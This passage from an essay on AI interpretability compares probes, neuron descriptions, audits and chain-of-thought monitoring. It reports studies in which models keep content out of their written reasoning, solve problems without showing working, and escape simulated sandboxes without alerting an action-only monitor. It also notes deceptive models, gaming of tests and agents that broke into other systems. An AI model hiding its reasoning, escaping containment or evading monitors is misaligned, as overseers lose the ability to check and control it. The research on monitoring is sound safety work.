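Nanda's team takes a position between the two. It has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, but still considers it one of several reasonable bets. The team recommends that researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on today's models that measures progress on it, and try the simplest methods first. These include asking the model, reading its written reasoning and training a simple classifier on its activations.

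The team learned this from its own work on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It had measured progress by how closely an autoencoder with few active features could reproduce a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, or for what purpose. Concrete tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on these features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The features did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a hidden goal in a model. The team then gave the method a lower priority.

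*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen measure improves. The worry is reasonable, because a method can raise a score without improving anyone's understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this danger. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a poor test but miss careful deception. They reply that a task can also measure understanding, for example by asking researchers to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving.

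Neither kind of score is final, but without such tasks researchers have no good way to tell when they are making no progress.

Researchers returned to studying individual neurons in autumn 2026, which reopened the argument over interpretability as a goal. Cammarata thinks researchers were discouraged because they misread the early evidence and then studied approximations of networks instead of the networks themselves. If so, bad tools partly explain the poor record that Hendrycks and Hiscott describe. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called Cammarata's essay the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

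Readable neurons matter only if they help with a task, by the standard of Nanda's team. The best evidence so far, from Shone and Dunlap, is mixed. Neurons helped auditors, but trained classifiers were usually better at detecting harmful text.

testingthewaters applies a different standard, the original reasons for reverse-engineering language models. Researchers wanted to explain surprising behaviour and to anticipate problems in models that nobody had yet built. Neuron descriptions that predict activations on ordinary text don't show that anyone can do this, because the surprises are likely to come from unusual text. Anticipating a new problem is also a much harder test than finding a fault that another researcher has planted.

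### Tests, audits and written reasoning

Anyone who wants to check a model without explaining its neurons has several options. Each depends on something that may not be available.

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Inputs that resemble later use, and a way to score the outputs | Rare failures, and models that behave differently in tests |
| Outcome audits | Records of real decisions and their effects | Causes, and disparities between groups that nobody compared |
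| Reading written reasoning | A model that writes down what it relies on | Steps that the model leaves out or doesn't need to write |
| Trained probes | Access to activations, and labelled examples | Misbehaviour unlike the examples |
| Neuron descriptions | Access to weights, and tested labels | Effects outside the labels, and the joint effect of many neurons |

A lender will usually learn more from tests with matched applications and audits of past decisions than from examining neurons, and at a lower cost. But an audit can begin only after people have received decisions. That may be tolerable for loans if the lender can compensate people, but an AI agent with access to a company's computers may do irreversible damage the first time it misbehaves.

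Developers therefore also monitor agents while they work, often by having another model read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors that see only actions and final outputs do far worse than those that read this reasoning. Longer reasoning also makes a model easier to monitor.

Simple tools can do well at extracting information from written reasoning. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared methods on nine tasks, and on six of them probes or word-count classifiers did better than language models acting as monitors. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had been won over by probes, a boring technique that works, and that safety would need a mix of methods.

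A portfolio of methods helps most when the methods fail in different cases. If a monitor misses 20% of attacks and a probe misses 50%, together they miss 10% when their failures are independent. If the probe catches only attacks that the monitor also catches, they still miss 20%. Neuron descriptions could be worth having even if they perform worse overall than other methods, as long as they catch faults that the others miss.

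### Reasoning that models no longer write down

Written reasoning is useful to a monitor because of how transformers work. Information passes through a fixed number of layers once for each token, so the model has to write a token and read it back to use a result from the last layer in another full pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the written reasoning to working memory and argues that a sufficiently long chain of successive steps must pass through it. The argument doesn't establish how much a model can do before it needs to write anything.

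Models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their working than they could before. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes.

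Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested, a pre-release one with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

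The mathematics result is a good reason to study what happens inside models. If GPT-6 Astra solves a problem without writing down the steps, it does the work in its activations, and a monitor that checks only text can't detect it. The sandbox result is weaker support because that monitor wasn't checking the model's reasoning.

Neither result shows that neuron descriptions can replace written reasoning. The best circuits so far explain tasks such as choosing a verb form or naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and even for these tasks researchers couldn't fully explain the connections between neurons. Forty minutes' worth of mathematics is far harder to explain. Nanda and colleagues say that most interpretability techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length.

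AISI doesn't assume that models' internals will stay readable either. An earlier report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), describes methods that look inside models as a promising but immature backstop. According to AISI's summary of the findings, future systems may lack representations that people can interpret, may not reason in text, and may be better at gaming tests than today's systems.

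Developers could instead try to keep reasoning visible. This would apply to language models Rudin's advice to build systems that people can read rather than rely on explaining them later. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among the researchers who in 2025 asked developers to report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Safety researchers now say that OpenAI's own Astra reasons less in visible text. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't gain capability at the expense of scrutiny.

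If readable reasoning makes a model less capable, developers must choose between readability and accuracy. London favoured accuracy, but his argument relied on treatments that trials had shown to work. AI agents that have already broken into other companies' systems have no comparable record.
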